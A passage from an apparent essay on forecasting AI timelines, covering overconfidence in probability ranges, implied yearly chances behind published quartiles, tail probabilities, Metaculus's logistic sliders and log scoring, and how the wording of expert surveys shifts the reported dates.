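O'Hagan found a hint of this when a small group on one of his courses gave probabilities for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. When "less than 60" was a single bin, its average probability was 7.7%. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the total was 10.4%, about a third more. Splitting "after 2060" into "2060 to 2100", "after 2100" and "never" would probably raise the total probability given to late dates in the same way.

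A forecaster can use both methods and compare the results. If her dates put 5% after 2090 but she gives that period 12% when she fills in bins, she should reconsider her late extreme date. Her actual belief may well lie between the two figures, since dates given directly tend to be too close together and bins may shift probability towards the extremes.

### What carries over to distant dates

These experiments asked about things like temperatures, football scores and past elections, not the dates of future technologies. They mostly used intervals of 80% to 95%, so they are better evidence about extreme dates than about quartiles. O'Hagan also suggests that researchers who write general-knowledge questions may favour surprising answers, which would make people look more overconfident than they are. Forecasts of the weather a month ahead avoid that problem, but people's ranges were still too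 narrow.

The best reason to expect the same error in AI forecasts comes from *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023), which separates uncertainty due to variation in the world from uncertainty due to ignorance. One question was how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. Commutes vary, and most people also don't know exactly how they vary, so their distributions should be wider than the real one. In three experiments, people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, even though people knew that their knowledge was limited.

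There is no population of first general AI systems whose dates we could tabulate. Nearly all the uncertainty about the date comes from ignorance, which is the kind of uncertainty these participants underestimated.

Expertise only partly corrects overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* summarises research in which experts made more accurate predictions than novices but also gave narrower ranges, so both groups were often similarly overconfident. Extensive practice with prompt, clear feedback does help. Someone forecasting a milestone in the 2040s can't get such feedback on that forecast, but can get some from AI questions that resolve sooner.

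So AI forecasts probably err in the same direction as quiz answers, but there is no good basis for widening every AI forecast by a fixed factor taken from quizzes. A forecaster whose early extreme is only 15 months away also has little room to move it earlier, but can move the late extreme later by decades.

### The yearly chance behind a set of quartiles

In June 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that his quartiles for the arrival of AI that could do most knowledge work were 2027, 2034 and 2045. These dates illustrate what the last check in the procedure can reveal.

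The yearly chance is the probability that the milestone happens in a given year if it has not happened before. When F rises from F₁ to F₂ over n years, the average yearly chance h is

h = 1 − ((1 − F₂) / (1 − F₁))^(1/n)

If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and likewise for the other dates, his quartiles imply the following.

| Period | Length | Chance that it happens in this period, if not before | Average yearly chance |
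|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 to end of 2027 | 1.5 years | 25% | 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 7 years | 33% | 5.6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 11 years | 50% | 6.1% |

Each period holds 25% of the original probability, but that 25% is a growing share of what remains.

The calculation suggests that "by 2027" means by the end of 2027. If it meant before 2027 begins, the 25% probability would have to fit into about six and a half months, a rate of roughly 41% a year, and the rate would then drop to 5.6% on New Year's Day. Alexander gives no reason for such a sharp drop on that date.

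Even then, the yearly chance falls by two-thirds between December 2027 and January 2028. Some decline is consistent with his reasons. He relies partly on a graph from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He reads the trend as reaching human level near the early end of his schedule. If AI has not reached that level by 2028, the trend has probably failed in some way, and he expects computing power to run short around then. He also mentions obstacles such as AI's weakness at learning continuously on the job.

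But these reasons suggest a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. Suppose the yearly chance is 11% in 2028, then 8%, 6%, 4%, 4%, 3% and 3% in the following years. The cumulative probability still reaches almost exactly 50% by the end of 2034, but the yearly chance then has to average 6.1% from 2035 to 2045, about twice its level in 2033 and 2034.

Alexander would need a reason for that recovery, such as researchers finding a way around whatever had stopped progress, or enough new computing capacity coming into use. Without one, he should change a date. If the yearly chance stayed at 3% after 2034, the remaining probability would take about 23 years to halve, which would put his upper quartile near 2057 instead of 2045. If he thought instead that about 6% a year was right from the start, his lower quartile would be early 2031 and his median 2037.

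Alexander would probably not defend the abrupt drop and later recovery as a considered view. He offers round numbers and says that he mostly defers to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, leaning towards the later of its members' dates. He may therefore have no separate reason for each part of his forecast. The calculation shows which date to reconsider first, though it doesn't show that his median is wrong.

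It also shows a problem after 2045. At 6.1% a year, the remaining probability halves every 11 years, so the 25% he leaves for after 2045 would shrink to 0.8% by the end of 2100 and to about one in 70,000 by the end of 2200. Yet he leaves probability on those dates mainly in case his whole view is mistaken, and the chance of such a mistake would not halve every 11 years. He would have to judge the far tail separately, because the quartiles do not determine it.

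### Small probabilities at the end of the range

Intuition is a poor guide to whether a tail probability should be 1%, 2% or 5%. The group that estimated China's medals for O'Hagan also set an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some gave a limit they were 95% confident of, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both cases. Most people evidently used the same idea of "very likely" for both requests.

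The forecaster can do better by naming the ways a milestone could fail to happen before the range ends, and breaking each into judgements of probabilities that aren't so small. The illustrative figures below are for a range that ends in 2200.

| Reason | Chance that the problem arises | Chance that it then lasts past 2200 | Contribution to the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs one of the required tests, or it becomes impossible to run | 5% | 20%, if judges accept no substitute | 1% |
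| A war, disaster or treaty halts AI development | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| The forecaster's model of progress is badly wrong | 10% | 50% | 5% |

If the three are independent, their combined probability is just under 8%. A forecaster who publishes a total of 1% has therefore left almost no room for being wrong about progress, and should be able to explain why. The chance of a long halt could account for a total of 2% by itself. A total of 5% or more is hard to arrive at without serious doubt about whether current methods, or their likely replacements, can reach the milestone.

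Ending the range at 2100 instead of 2200 would raise the probability contributed by a halt, because the halt would not have to last as long. It would hardly change the probability contributed by a defective test, because the defect does not depend on the date. The contribution from a defective test gives no information about AI, so a reader who cares more about the technology than the question should leave it out.

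People who agree on all three quartiles can reasonably differ tenfold in the tail. For example, two forecasters might both accept Alexander's dates, which leave 25% after 2045, but one puts 1% after 2200 and the other puts 10%. The first therefore thinks that if AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2045, there is a 4% chance that it still won't have by the end of 2200, while the second puts that chance at 40%.

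The first may reason that people can solve almost any technical problem they care about in 155 years, given how much has changed since 1870. The second may reason that two more decades of enormous effort without success would be strong evidence of an obstacle nobody understands. Their quartiles don't favor either view, and the two could hold these different views even if they agreed on every date up to 2045.

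Part of a tenfold gap can also come from how forecasters estimate the tail. Listing reasons one by one divides the tail into smaller bins, which tends to raise its total probability. A forecaster who instead treats everything after 2200 as a single remote possibility may forget about wars and badly worded tests. It helps to estimate the tail both as a whole and from its parts. If the results are 1% and 8%, the forecaster can return to the largest part, here a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and a 50% chance that the error delays the milestone past 2200, and decide whether she believes both numbers.

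## Entering a distribution on Metaculus and how it is scored

On a Metaculus question page, a forecaster turns her dates into a distribution by dragging sliders that set the centre and width of a bell curve. The curve is a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal distribution but has heavier tails. When its two sides are equally wide, its cumulative distribution is

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/s))

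where m is the median and s sets the width. F reaches one quarter at m − s ln 3 and three quarters at m + s ln 3, so

interquartile range = 2s ln 3 ≈ 2.2s

Metaculus lets the forecaster move the slider on each side without moving the centre, so she can make one side wider than the other. A symmetrical curve requires two numbers, a median and an interquartile range, and a lopsided one requires three. These numbers determine the probability of every other date, including very late ones.

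### What one curve implies about late dates

On a question with an evenly spaced time axis, a forecaster might put her median at the start of 2032 and her quartiles at 2028 and 2036. Her interquartile range is then 8 years, and dividing it by 2.2 gives an s of about 3.6 years.

On a symmetrical logistic curve, the odds that the milestone has happened triple every s ln 3 years, which is four years here. They are 1 to 1 at the start of 2032, 3 to 1 in 2036, 9 to 1 in 2040 and 2,187 to 1 in 2060. The chance of a date after the start of 2060 is therefore about 0.05%. The forecaster may never have thought about 2060, and few people would reach a figure that low if they estimated the tail separately by listing the ways the milestone could be delayed.

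In 2018, Metaculus replaced the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has thicker tails that Metaculus described as "slightly less punishing". A normal curve with the same quartiles would put the probability of a date after 2060 at about 1 in 850,000.

The tail probabilities published for a Metaculus question can closely follow the curve. *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) was a question about how the best forecasting program would do against the top five people in a tournament. The pooled forecast of 82 people had a median of 56.9%, quartiles of 43.75% and 67.4%, and probabilities of 0.8% for a result below zero and 2.2% for one above 100%. A single symmetrical logistic curve with the same median and interquartile range would give 0.5% and 1.8%. Most of the tail probability could therefore be a by-product of the quartiles rather than a separate judgement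 about extreme results.

The choice of axis also affects the forecast. If the axis is logarithmic, the sliders presumably shape the curve on that scale, so a symmetrical curve covers more years in its later half. Suppose the range runs from 2020 to 2200 with a zero point in 2018, and the forecaster again sets a lower quartile of 2028 and a median of 2032. If her curve is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, her upper quartile is mid-2037 instead of 2036, and the chance of a date after 2060 is 2.7%, about 60 times as high as on a linear axis.

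A logistic curve also puts some probability on early dates, even when those dates are no longer possible. In the plain-axis example, F is 19% in early October 2026. If the forecaster is sure that no system has qualified yet, this curve misstates her view. Removing the past dates moves the median from January 2032 to the middle of 2033. She should check F at today's date before she submits.

### Adding a late curve

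A forecaster may think that current methods will probably reach the milestone in the early 2030s, but that if they fail, it will take a new idea and several more decades. A single bell-shaped curve can't represent that view, but Metaculus lets her add more curves and give each a weight. The limit is five logistic curves according to the site's general FAQ, while its guide to forecasting lets users "add up to four". These probably describe the same limit, with four curves added to the one already on the chart.

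The combined distribution is the weighted average of the separate ones. With weights of 90% and 10%,

F(t) = 0.9 F₁(t) + 0.1 F₂(t)

Let F₁ be the curve from the plain-axis example, and let F₂ have a median at the start of 2070 and quartiles in 2055 and 2085. The last column shows the dates where F reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

| | One curve | With a late curve at 10% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | January 2028 | June 2028 |
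| Median | January 2032 | September 2032 |
| Upper quartile | January 2036 | August 2037 |
| Interquartile range | 8 years | 9.2 years |
| Chance of a date after the start of 2060 | 0.05% | 6.8% |
| Chance of a date after the start of 2100 | Practically zero | 1.0% |

Adding the late curve makes a date after 2060 about 150 times as likely but moves the median by only eight months. Someone who sees only the quartiles would hardly notice the difference.

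Even this curve gives dates after 2200 a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. A forecaster who thinks there is a real chance of "never" has to put probability beyond the open upper bound by adding another component, moving its slider all the way to the late end and setting its weight. Part of a logistic curve can remain inside the range even when its centre lies beyond the bound, so a weight of 5% may put less than 5% outside. The table under the chart shows the probability outside the range, and she can raise the weight until that figure matches her belief.

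People who forecast with programs have more freedom. The Metaculus API, through which programs submit forecasts, used to take a few parameters of a logistic curve, such as its centre and width. It now takes points on the cumulative distribution, so a program can submit any shape within certain limits. The documentation suggests choosing a few percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th, and joining them with straight lines.

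This would suit the forecaster whose five dates for the general AI question were the ends of 2027, 2030, 2033, 2041 and 2090. A symmetrical logistic curve with her median and her 11-year interquartile range would put the quartiles in mid-2028 and mid-2039, both more than two years too early. It would also leave a probability of about 0.001% after 2090, instead of the 5% she wants. Widening the late side could correct the quartiles, but would still leave only about 0.04% after 2090 if that side kept its logistic shape.

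### The limits on what Metaculus stores

However a forecaster draws the curve, the 201 values of F that Metaculus stores have to meet certain conditions. For a standard date question, Metaculus's API documentation gives these:

| Part of the distribution | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 steps | F rises by at least 0.00005 | At least 1% of the probability lies inside the range, spread evenly |
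| Each of the 200 steps | F rises by at most 0.2 | Nearly all the probability needs at least five steps |
| Open lower bound | First value is at least 0.001 | At least 0.1% lies before the range |
| Open upper bound | Last value is at most 0.999 | At least 0.1% lies after the range |

The first value is exactly 0 if the lower bound is closed, and the last is exactly 1 if the upper bound is closed. Programs were once allowed a larger maximum step than people. In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, Metaculus announced that it was cutting the limit for programs from 0.59 to 0.2 to match the sliders, and that it expected the change to affect few forecasts.

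The code that Metaculus provides for preparing a submission builds in the same minimums. When both bounds are open, it replaces the forecaster's F with

0.988 F + 0.01x + 0.001

where x is the position in the range, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The first term keeps 98.8% of her own distribution. The second spreads 1% evenly over the range, and the constants leave 0.1% beyond each end. The code then caps any step that is too steep.

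A displayed outside-range probability of 0.1% is the lowest figure a forecaster can enter at an open bound. It doesn't distinguish someone who considers the outcome impossible from someone who never thought about it. The 0.1% before March 2020 on the weakly general AI question is this minimum. The 2.3% after 2200 is 23 times the minimum, so the minimum can't explain it. A single logistic curve with that question's median and quartiles, even a lopsided one, wouldn't put a noticeable probability there either. Some forecasters must have entered very wide curves or curves centered on late dates, though the pooled figure doesn't show how carefully they chose the probability after 2200.

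The 1% spread evenly inside the range can distort late dates more than the 0.1% outside it, though it receives less attention. On an evenly spaced range from 2020 to 2200, the forecaster's single curve gives 0.05% to dates after 2060. The code adds about 0.8% from the evenly spread part and 0.1% beyond 2200, so Metaculus would store about 0.9%, nearly all of it added by the code. The same adjustment has little effect on the forecast with the late curve, raising the probability after 2060 from 6.8% to 7.6%.

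### Scoring a date inside the range

Metaculus scores forecasts with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This score is proper, meaning that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show that a simpler rule, awarding the probability itself, lacks this property. Under that rule, someone who believes that a six has a one-in-six chance would average 0.72 points by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so they would gain by exaggerating. Under the log score, the same reports average −0.45 and −0.54, so reporting 17% is better.

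No single instant has a positive probability, so for a date inside the range Metaculus uses the density there:

log score = ln(density at the outcome)

Metaculus measures density on a scale where the whole range has length 1. A flat forecast has a density of 1 everywhere, and a forecast that is nine times as dense around the correct date has a density of 9 there. Metaculus adds 0.01 to every density, which stops a badly wrong forecast from scoring minus infinity. This is the same 1% as in the stored values, since 0.00005 per step over 200 steps is 0.01.

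Because log scores are hard to read, Metaculus converts them into two others. The baseline score compares a forecast with a nearly ignorant one:

baseline score = 100 × (ln(density) − ln(b)) / 2

Here b is 1 if both bounds are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are. The ignorant forecast puts 5% beyond each open bound and spreads the rest evenly. The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average of the others', so the peer scores on a question add up to zero. Metaculus apparently halves the result for dates and other continuous quantities, as it does for the baseline score. The best and worst peer scores it lists, +408 and −408, are consistent only with halving.

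The score depends only on the density at the outcome, so a near miss earns no credit. Suppose a question's range is 2020 to 2200 and the milestone comes at the start of 2028. One person put almost all the probability between 2033 and 2038, and another put almost all of it in the 2150s. Both would have a density close to 0.01 at the outcome and a baseline score of about −225. When Metaculus redesigned its scores in 2023, it considered a method that uses the whole distribution and would reward the first person's smaller error. It surveyed its users, found them fairly evenly split and kept the old method, which is simpler.

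Metaculus also prefers the log score to the Brier score, a common alternative based on squared errors, because the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. This sensitivity is useful for AI milestones, where a forecaster's tail probabilities may matter as much as her median.

### Scoring a date outside the range

Metaculus has no density for dates beyond a question's range, only a total probability. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, it scores an outcome beyond either bound like a yes/no question about whether the result lies past that bound, so the log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to that side.

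The baseline score almost certainly compares P with the 5% that the ignorant forecast puts there, which gives 100 × (ln P − ln 0.05) / 2. The ordinary yes/no formula, which compares P with 50%, would give −897 for a probability of 0.1%, far below the −230 that Metaculus lists as the worst possible baseline score on a continuous question.

Two forecasts on the 2020–2200 range, with both bounds open, illustrate this. The first is the single curve with a median of 2032. The second gives that curve 95% of the weight and puts the other 5% beyond 2200. The scores are for a single moment and account for the small adjustments Metaculus makes.

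| | Milestone comes at the start of 2028 | Milestone comes after 2200 or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Single curve** | | |
| Density or probability at the outcome | 9.2 | 0.1% |
| Log score | 2.22 | −6.91 |
| Baseline score | +116 | −196 |
| **With 5% beyond 2200** | | |
| Density or probability at the outcome | 8.7 | 5.0% |
| Log score | 2.16 | −2.99 |
| Baseline score | +113 | 0 |

If these were the only two forecasts, the single curve would have a peer score of about +3 in the first case and −196 in the second, and the other forecast would have about −3 and +196.

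Putting 5% beyond the bound lowers a forecaster's score by less than 3 points if the milestone comes in 2028 and raises it by 196 if the milestone never comes. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks the chance of an outcome after 2200 is above about 1.3%. In theory, then, the scoring gives forecasters a strong reason to take the far tail seriously.

The 180-year range inflates the baseline score of +116 by making the ignorant forecast very easy to beat. Someone who spread all the probability evenly from 2020 to 2100 would score about +45 for an outcome in 2028, just for ruling out the 22nd century. By comparison, the median score on Metaculus's resolved continuous questions was +14 in November 2023. The peer score doesn't have this problem, because the other forecasters have ruled out the 22nd century too.

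### Why early resolution shrinks a score

These scores are for a single moment, and Metaculus averages them over the whole period the question was scheduled to be open. A forecast counts for as long as it stands, and time before a person's first forecast scores zero. In Metaculus's example, a yes/no question is open for five days and resolves as "yes". A forecaster misses the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it at 70% on the fourth and says 80% on the fifth. Her daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

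If the question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as zero. People who were right often find this unfair, but without it forecasters could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early outcome. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing his job at a review this week and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. An honest forecaster would put the chance that he loses it by the end of the year at 24% this week, and at 5% afterwards if he keeps it. A forecaster trying to exploit early resolution would say 99% this week and then 5%.

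| Average baseline score | Honest forecasts | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging only until the outcome | +36 | +68 |
| Averaging over the whole year | +56 | +48 |

In the first row, if Alex is dismissed this week, he gets the full score for a forecast that stood for only a few days. If he survives the review, the bad forecast counts for only one week in 52. Averaging over a fixed period gives that week the same weight in both cases. Date questions have the same asymmetry, since only an early milestone can end them early. Without a fixed averaging period, forecasters could improve their scores by predicting every month that a breakthrough will come the next month.

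For a question with a distant closing date, the rule removes nearly all of the reward for a good forecast of an early date. Suppose a question is open from the start of 2020 to the start of 2200, and the milestone comes at the start of 2028. Only 8 of the 180 years, or about 4%, count. A forecaster who held the single curve from the first day would score about +5 instead of +116. Someone who entered the same curve in early October 2026 would score about +0.8.

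Metaculus has scheduled at least one question to close that far away. RyanBeck's question about world GDP growth opened in October 2022 and is due to close in January 2123.

A question writer could set an earlier closing date, since forecasting may end long before the question resolves. If the same question closed at the start of 2030, an outcome in 2028 would count for 8 years out of 10. But nobody could revise a forecast after that, so readers would no longer get a current estimate. If the milestone had not come by then, forecasters would still have to wait for their scores.

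### What motivates a careful forecast

Under a proper score, forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe, but the score doesn't settle how much work they should put into forming that belief or whether they should forecast at all. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays this objection from the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who were criticising Metaculus's old points system. Under that system, a user could sometimes gain points even by being as wrong as possible. New scores replaced it in 2023, but the objection about effort still applies.

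Suppose a week of research in October 2026 lets someone raise the probability density she assigns to the eventual date by half. This adds about 20 points to her baseline score at any given moment. On a month-long question, she would keep all 20 points if she forecast at the start and the question stayed open for the full month. On the question that closes in 2200, she would keep 0.14 points if the outcome came at the start of 2028.

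Many more points are at stake in the far tail, but they are no better as an incentive. A forecaster who leaves only 0.1% beyond 2200 risks losing nearly 200 points, but not until then. The log score's sensitivity to small probabilities therefore gives forecasters the least incentive to be careful on questions with the longest tails. They have more reason to be careful about outcomes due in the next few years, though even there the reward is small.

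Forecasters can also easily copy the community prediction. Metaculus hides it when a question opens, by default for two or three days, so that early forecasters have to think for themselves. After that, anyone can match it, and on a question that opened in 2020 this has been possible for years. The community prediction usually beats most individual forecasters, so a copier can expect a respectable score without doing any research.

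Long questions can hurt a person's ranking. Metaculus ranks people by their average peer score, and for anyone with fewer than 40 questions it counts the missing ones as zeros. Suppose someone with 40 questions and an average of +20 enters a long question late and is consistently 20 points better than the other forecasters until it resolves. If her forecast covers 0.7% of the question's lifetime, she scores 0.14 points on it and her average falls to 19.5. Metaculus has suggested weighting each question by how long the person's forecast stood, which would leave her average at 20.

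Metaculus already reduces the problem by grouping questions of similar length in its rankings. When it launched the new scores, it explained that long questions count towards medals that cover longer periods. People who forecast distant dates therefore compete mainly with others whose scores have shrunk in the same way, although they may wait many years for the medal.

The remaining motives are mostly curiosity, reputation and the wish to influence a number that other people read. These can produce careful work, and some volunteers explain their forecasts at length in the comments. But a reader can't tell from the published curve how long each forecast took.

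### Spot scores and short questions

A spot score uses only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, normally when Metaculus reveals the community prediction. It grew out of a complaint that time-averaging penalises people with good judgement who don't have time to keep updating their forecasts. While discussing its 2023 redesign, Metaculus proposed scoring people either at the end of the hidden period or 10% of the way through a question's life.

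For a milestone in 2028, a spot score taken earlier would give the single curve its full +116 instead of +5. It would also reward independent judgement if Metaculus took it before revealing the community prediction. But Metaculus can't calculate a spot score until the outcome is known, so it doesn't help with a milestone that takes a century. Taking the score 10% of the way through a 180-year question also works poorly, because that would be in 2038, ten years after the milestone in this example. And a spot score gives forecasters no reason to update after it is taken, which is why Metaculus introduced time-averaging.

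Tournaments with many short-term questions can give a forecaster hundreds of results to learn from in a few months, whereas the weakly general AI question will produce only one. Metaculus runs a contest for forecasting programs three times a year, each with 300 to 500 questions and a $50,000 prize pool. It also runs a series of two-week contests, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Neither requires entrants to update their forecasts. In its analysis of one benchmark, Metaculus used spot peer scores to compare its own test programs on 327 questions.

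Prizes can also distort forecasts. Nuño Sempere, who first suggested the idea behind the peer score, and a co-author point out that trying to finish among the top few is different from trying to be accurate. A contestant who is behind may do better with an extreme forecast that is probably wrong, especially if the contest has few questions. Metaculus now divides the prize pool among everyone whose peer scores add up to a positive total, in proportion to the square of that total. A total of 200 earns four times as much as a total of 100, so the rule still rewards some risk-taking, but luck largely averages out over many independent questions.

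A good record on short questions, such as next month's share prices or next quarter's AI benchmark results, is evidence that someone handles probabilities well, but weaker evidence that they can judge how long an unsolved problem will take. The spring contest for programs had no date questions, so an entrant could win it without drawing a distribution over dates.

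## Asking experts for dates or for probabilities

Survey respondents have only a few minutes, so they rarely draw a full distribution. Researchers usually ask them for three points on the cumulative distribution F and fill in the rest with a formula. They can ask for each point in two ways. In a fixed-year question, respondents are given a year and estimate the probability that the milestone will have happened by then. In a fixed-probability question, they are given a probability and estimate the year by which the milestone will have happened with that probability.

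Dates and probabilities are points on the same cumulative probability curve, so someone whose 50% year is 2040 should say "50%" when asked how likely the milestone is by 2040. But in surveys about AI, people asked for years have usually given much earlier forecasts than people asked for probabilities.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey in the AI Impacts series. In May and June 2016 the researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when machines would outdo human workers at every task, which the series calls "high-level machine intelligence".

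Each person got a random selection of the survey's questions, with the date questions in one of two wordings. The fixed-probability wording asked in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other wording asked for the chance within set numbers of years, but published accounts differ on which numbers. Grace and colleagues give 10, 25 and 50, while Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, say the 2016 survey used 10, 20 and 40. The second version is probably right for this question, because Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked it again of some of the same people in 2019 and deliberately kept the same years. Two members of their team had also worked on the 2016 survey.

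To measure the effect of the wording, Grace and colleagues estimated each person's median and compared the medians after allowing for region, gender, seniority and citations. Respondents given the fixed-probability wording put the milestone about 29% closer (the logarithm of the number of years fell by 0.34, and e^(−0.34) is about 0.71). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1% to 49%. Region had a larger effect in the same analysis. People who had been undergraduates in North America gave medians nearly three times as far away as people who had been undergraduates in Asia.

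The gap between the wordings appeared in every date question and in the pilot studies. Earlier research on forecasting had found similar gaps but left it unclear which wording was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. Their headline figure, a 50% chance within 45 years, comes from that average.

### What later surveys found

| Survey | Who answered | Years in the fixed-year wording | Forecasts under the fixed-probability wording |
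|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 10, 20 and 40 ahead (or 10, 25 and 50) | 29% shorter |
| 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | 10, 20 and 50 ahead | 57% shorter |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Usually 10, 20 and 50 ahead | 50% shorter |
| May 2024, on subjective experience in AI | 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults | 2024, 2034 and 2100 | No significant difference in medians |

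All four used 10%, 50% and 90% in the fixed-probability wording.

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, question wording was the only significant predictor of a person's median in the analysis that included both personal characteristics and survey features. That survey also used an easier milestone, at which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that changes like this limit comparisons with 2016. They don't affect the gap between the two wordings in 2019, because everyone newly contacted that year had the same definition.

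The clearest figures come from the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each wording and kept each person on the same wording throughout to avoid confusion. Among respondents asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached, the forecast reached 50% in 17 years, or about 2040. Among those asked for the probability by a given year, it reached 50% in 34 years, or about 2057. The published year, 2047, combines the two forecasts.

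The combined forecast gave a 10% probability within 4 years and 50% within 24, which is close to what a constant yearly chance would produce. On that assumption, a median of 17 years means a 56% probability within 20 years, while a median of 34 years means about 33%, a difference that matters to anyone planning for the next two decades. Averaging those two curves gives a median of 23.6 years, close to the published 24. A survey with only one of the wordings would have produced a median seven years earlier or ten years later from the same population of researchers.

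The 17-year gap is also larger than the most widely reported change in the series, the 13 years by which the forecast moved closer between 2022 and 2023. The wording doesn't explain that change, however, because Grace and colleagues still found it when they looked only at people given the fixed-probability wording. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

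It is less clear whether the gap persisted in the latest round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results as "sooner than we thought". Portfolio.hu describes the question only as asking when the probability would reach 50%, and gives one combined year, 2042, which doesn't show how far apart the two groups were. The five-year move from 2047 to 2042 is small compared with the gap between the groups in 2023, so its significance is hard to judge without each group's figure.

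### Tasks or occupations

Another change of wording has a still larger effect. Some respondents forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their dates are decades later than those for machines that can do every task, though the two should be close, since such machines could presumably do every job. In 2016 the forecasts were 45 years away for every task and 122 for every occupation. In 2023 they were 2047 and 2116, and in the latest round 2042 and 2098.

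Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they point to two differences in the 2023 questionnaire. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. A survey could test this by leaving out the preliminary questions for half the respondents.

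### Why years and probabilities give different answers

The two kinds of question may produce different forecasts because some experts think the milestone might never happen. A sceptic can answer a fixed-year question by giving a low probability for every year. A fixed-probability question asks for the year when the chance reaches, for example, 90%, and someone who sees a 20% chance that the milestone never happens cannot name one. She may enter a very distant year, or she may answer as if the milestone were certain to happen, which makes all her dates too early.

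Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that the fixed-probability wording in their survey didn't let people choose "never". They asked about that possibility separately, and the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. The mean was 29%, because some researchers thought AI was very unlikely ever to have it.

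Those figures help in judging how much of the 2023 gap "never" could explain. Suppose the fixed-probability group ignored it, so that their 17 years is the median only if the milestone happens at all. If q is the chance of "never", and the yearly chance is otherwise constant, the full curve is

F(t) = (1 − q)(1 − 2^(−t/17))

The median moves from 17 years to 20 if q is 10%, and to 24 if q is 20%. It reaches 34 only if q is one third. The typical researcher probably doesn't give "never" a one-in-three chance for high-level machine intelligence, so this explanation doesn't seem to account for the whole gap. It may still account for a good part of the gap, because AI Impacts averages people's curves and a minority of firm sceptics can shift the average a lot.

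The answers about subjective experience also show a second pattern. These are the median responses:

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked for a probability** | | |
| Already in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| **Asked for a year** | | |
| 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in medians between people asked for years and people asked for probabilities. But the two groups' answers about the end of the century differed widely. Researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90% said 2100, while those asked for the probability by 2100 said 70%. Members of the public put the 90% year at 2075, but those asked about 2100 gave a probability of 60%.

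For early dates, the difference is reversed. A straight line between the researchers' 10% year and their 50% year gives 18% in 2034, lower than the 25% that the other group gave. Ignoring "never" can't explain this, because it would raise the fixed-probability curve at every date. Perhaps people who have to give a percentage choose one too close to the middle of the scale, which makes their answers too high for early dates and too low for late ones. The two curves would then cross, and a comparison of medians could miss the difference entirely.

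A third possibility is that people take the numbers in a question as hints. A researcher asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may infer that something interesting happens in those years, much as a row of bins can suggest which outcomes deserve some probability. The survey on subjective experience fits this idea, since it used different years and found no gap in medians. But it's weak evidence, because the survey also differed in topic, in who answered and in how the curves were fitted. A better test would keep the milestone the same, randomly vary the years and check whether the fitted median moves with them.

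Asking for a date also doesn't always produce the more optimistic forecast. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel two questions about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the hours a task takes a human expert. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. The other question asked when the figure would reach 8 hours, and the median expert said 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the date forecast implies that each doubling after 2026 would take 2.4 to 3.2 years.

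The experts may have expected an abrupt slowdown, or doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks. But it would be a strange coincidence if the slowdown began exactly where one question ended and the other began.

 More likely, many answered the two questions separately and never compared them.

Anyone commissioning a survey can guard against this by asking some respondents for dates and others for probabilities, then publishing the results separately. Asking each respondent both questions and showing them where their answers conflict would reveal more, but it takes more time than most respondents will give.

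### From three answers to a whole curve

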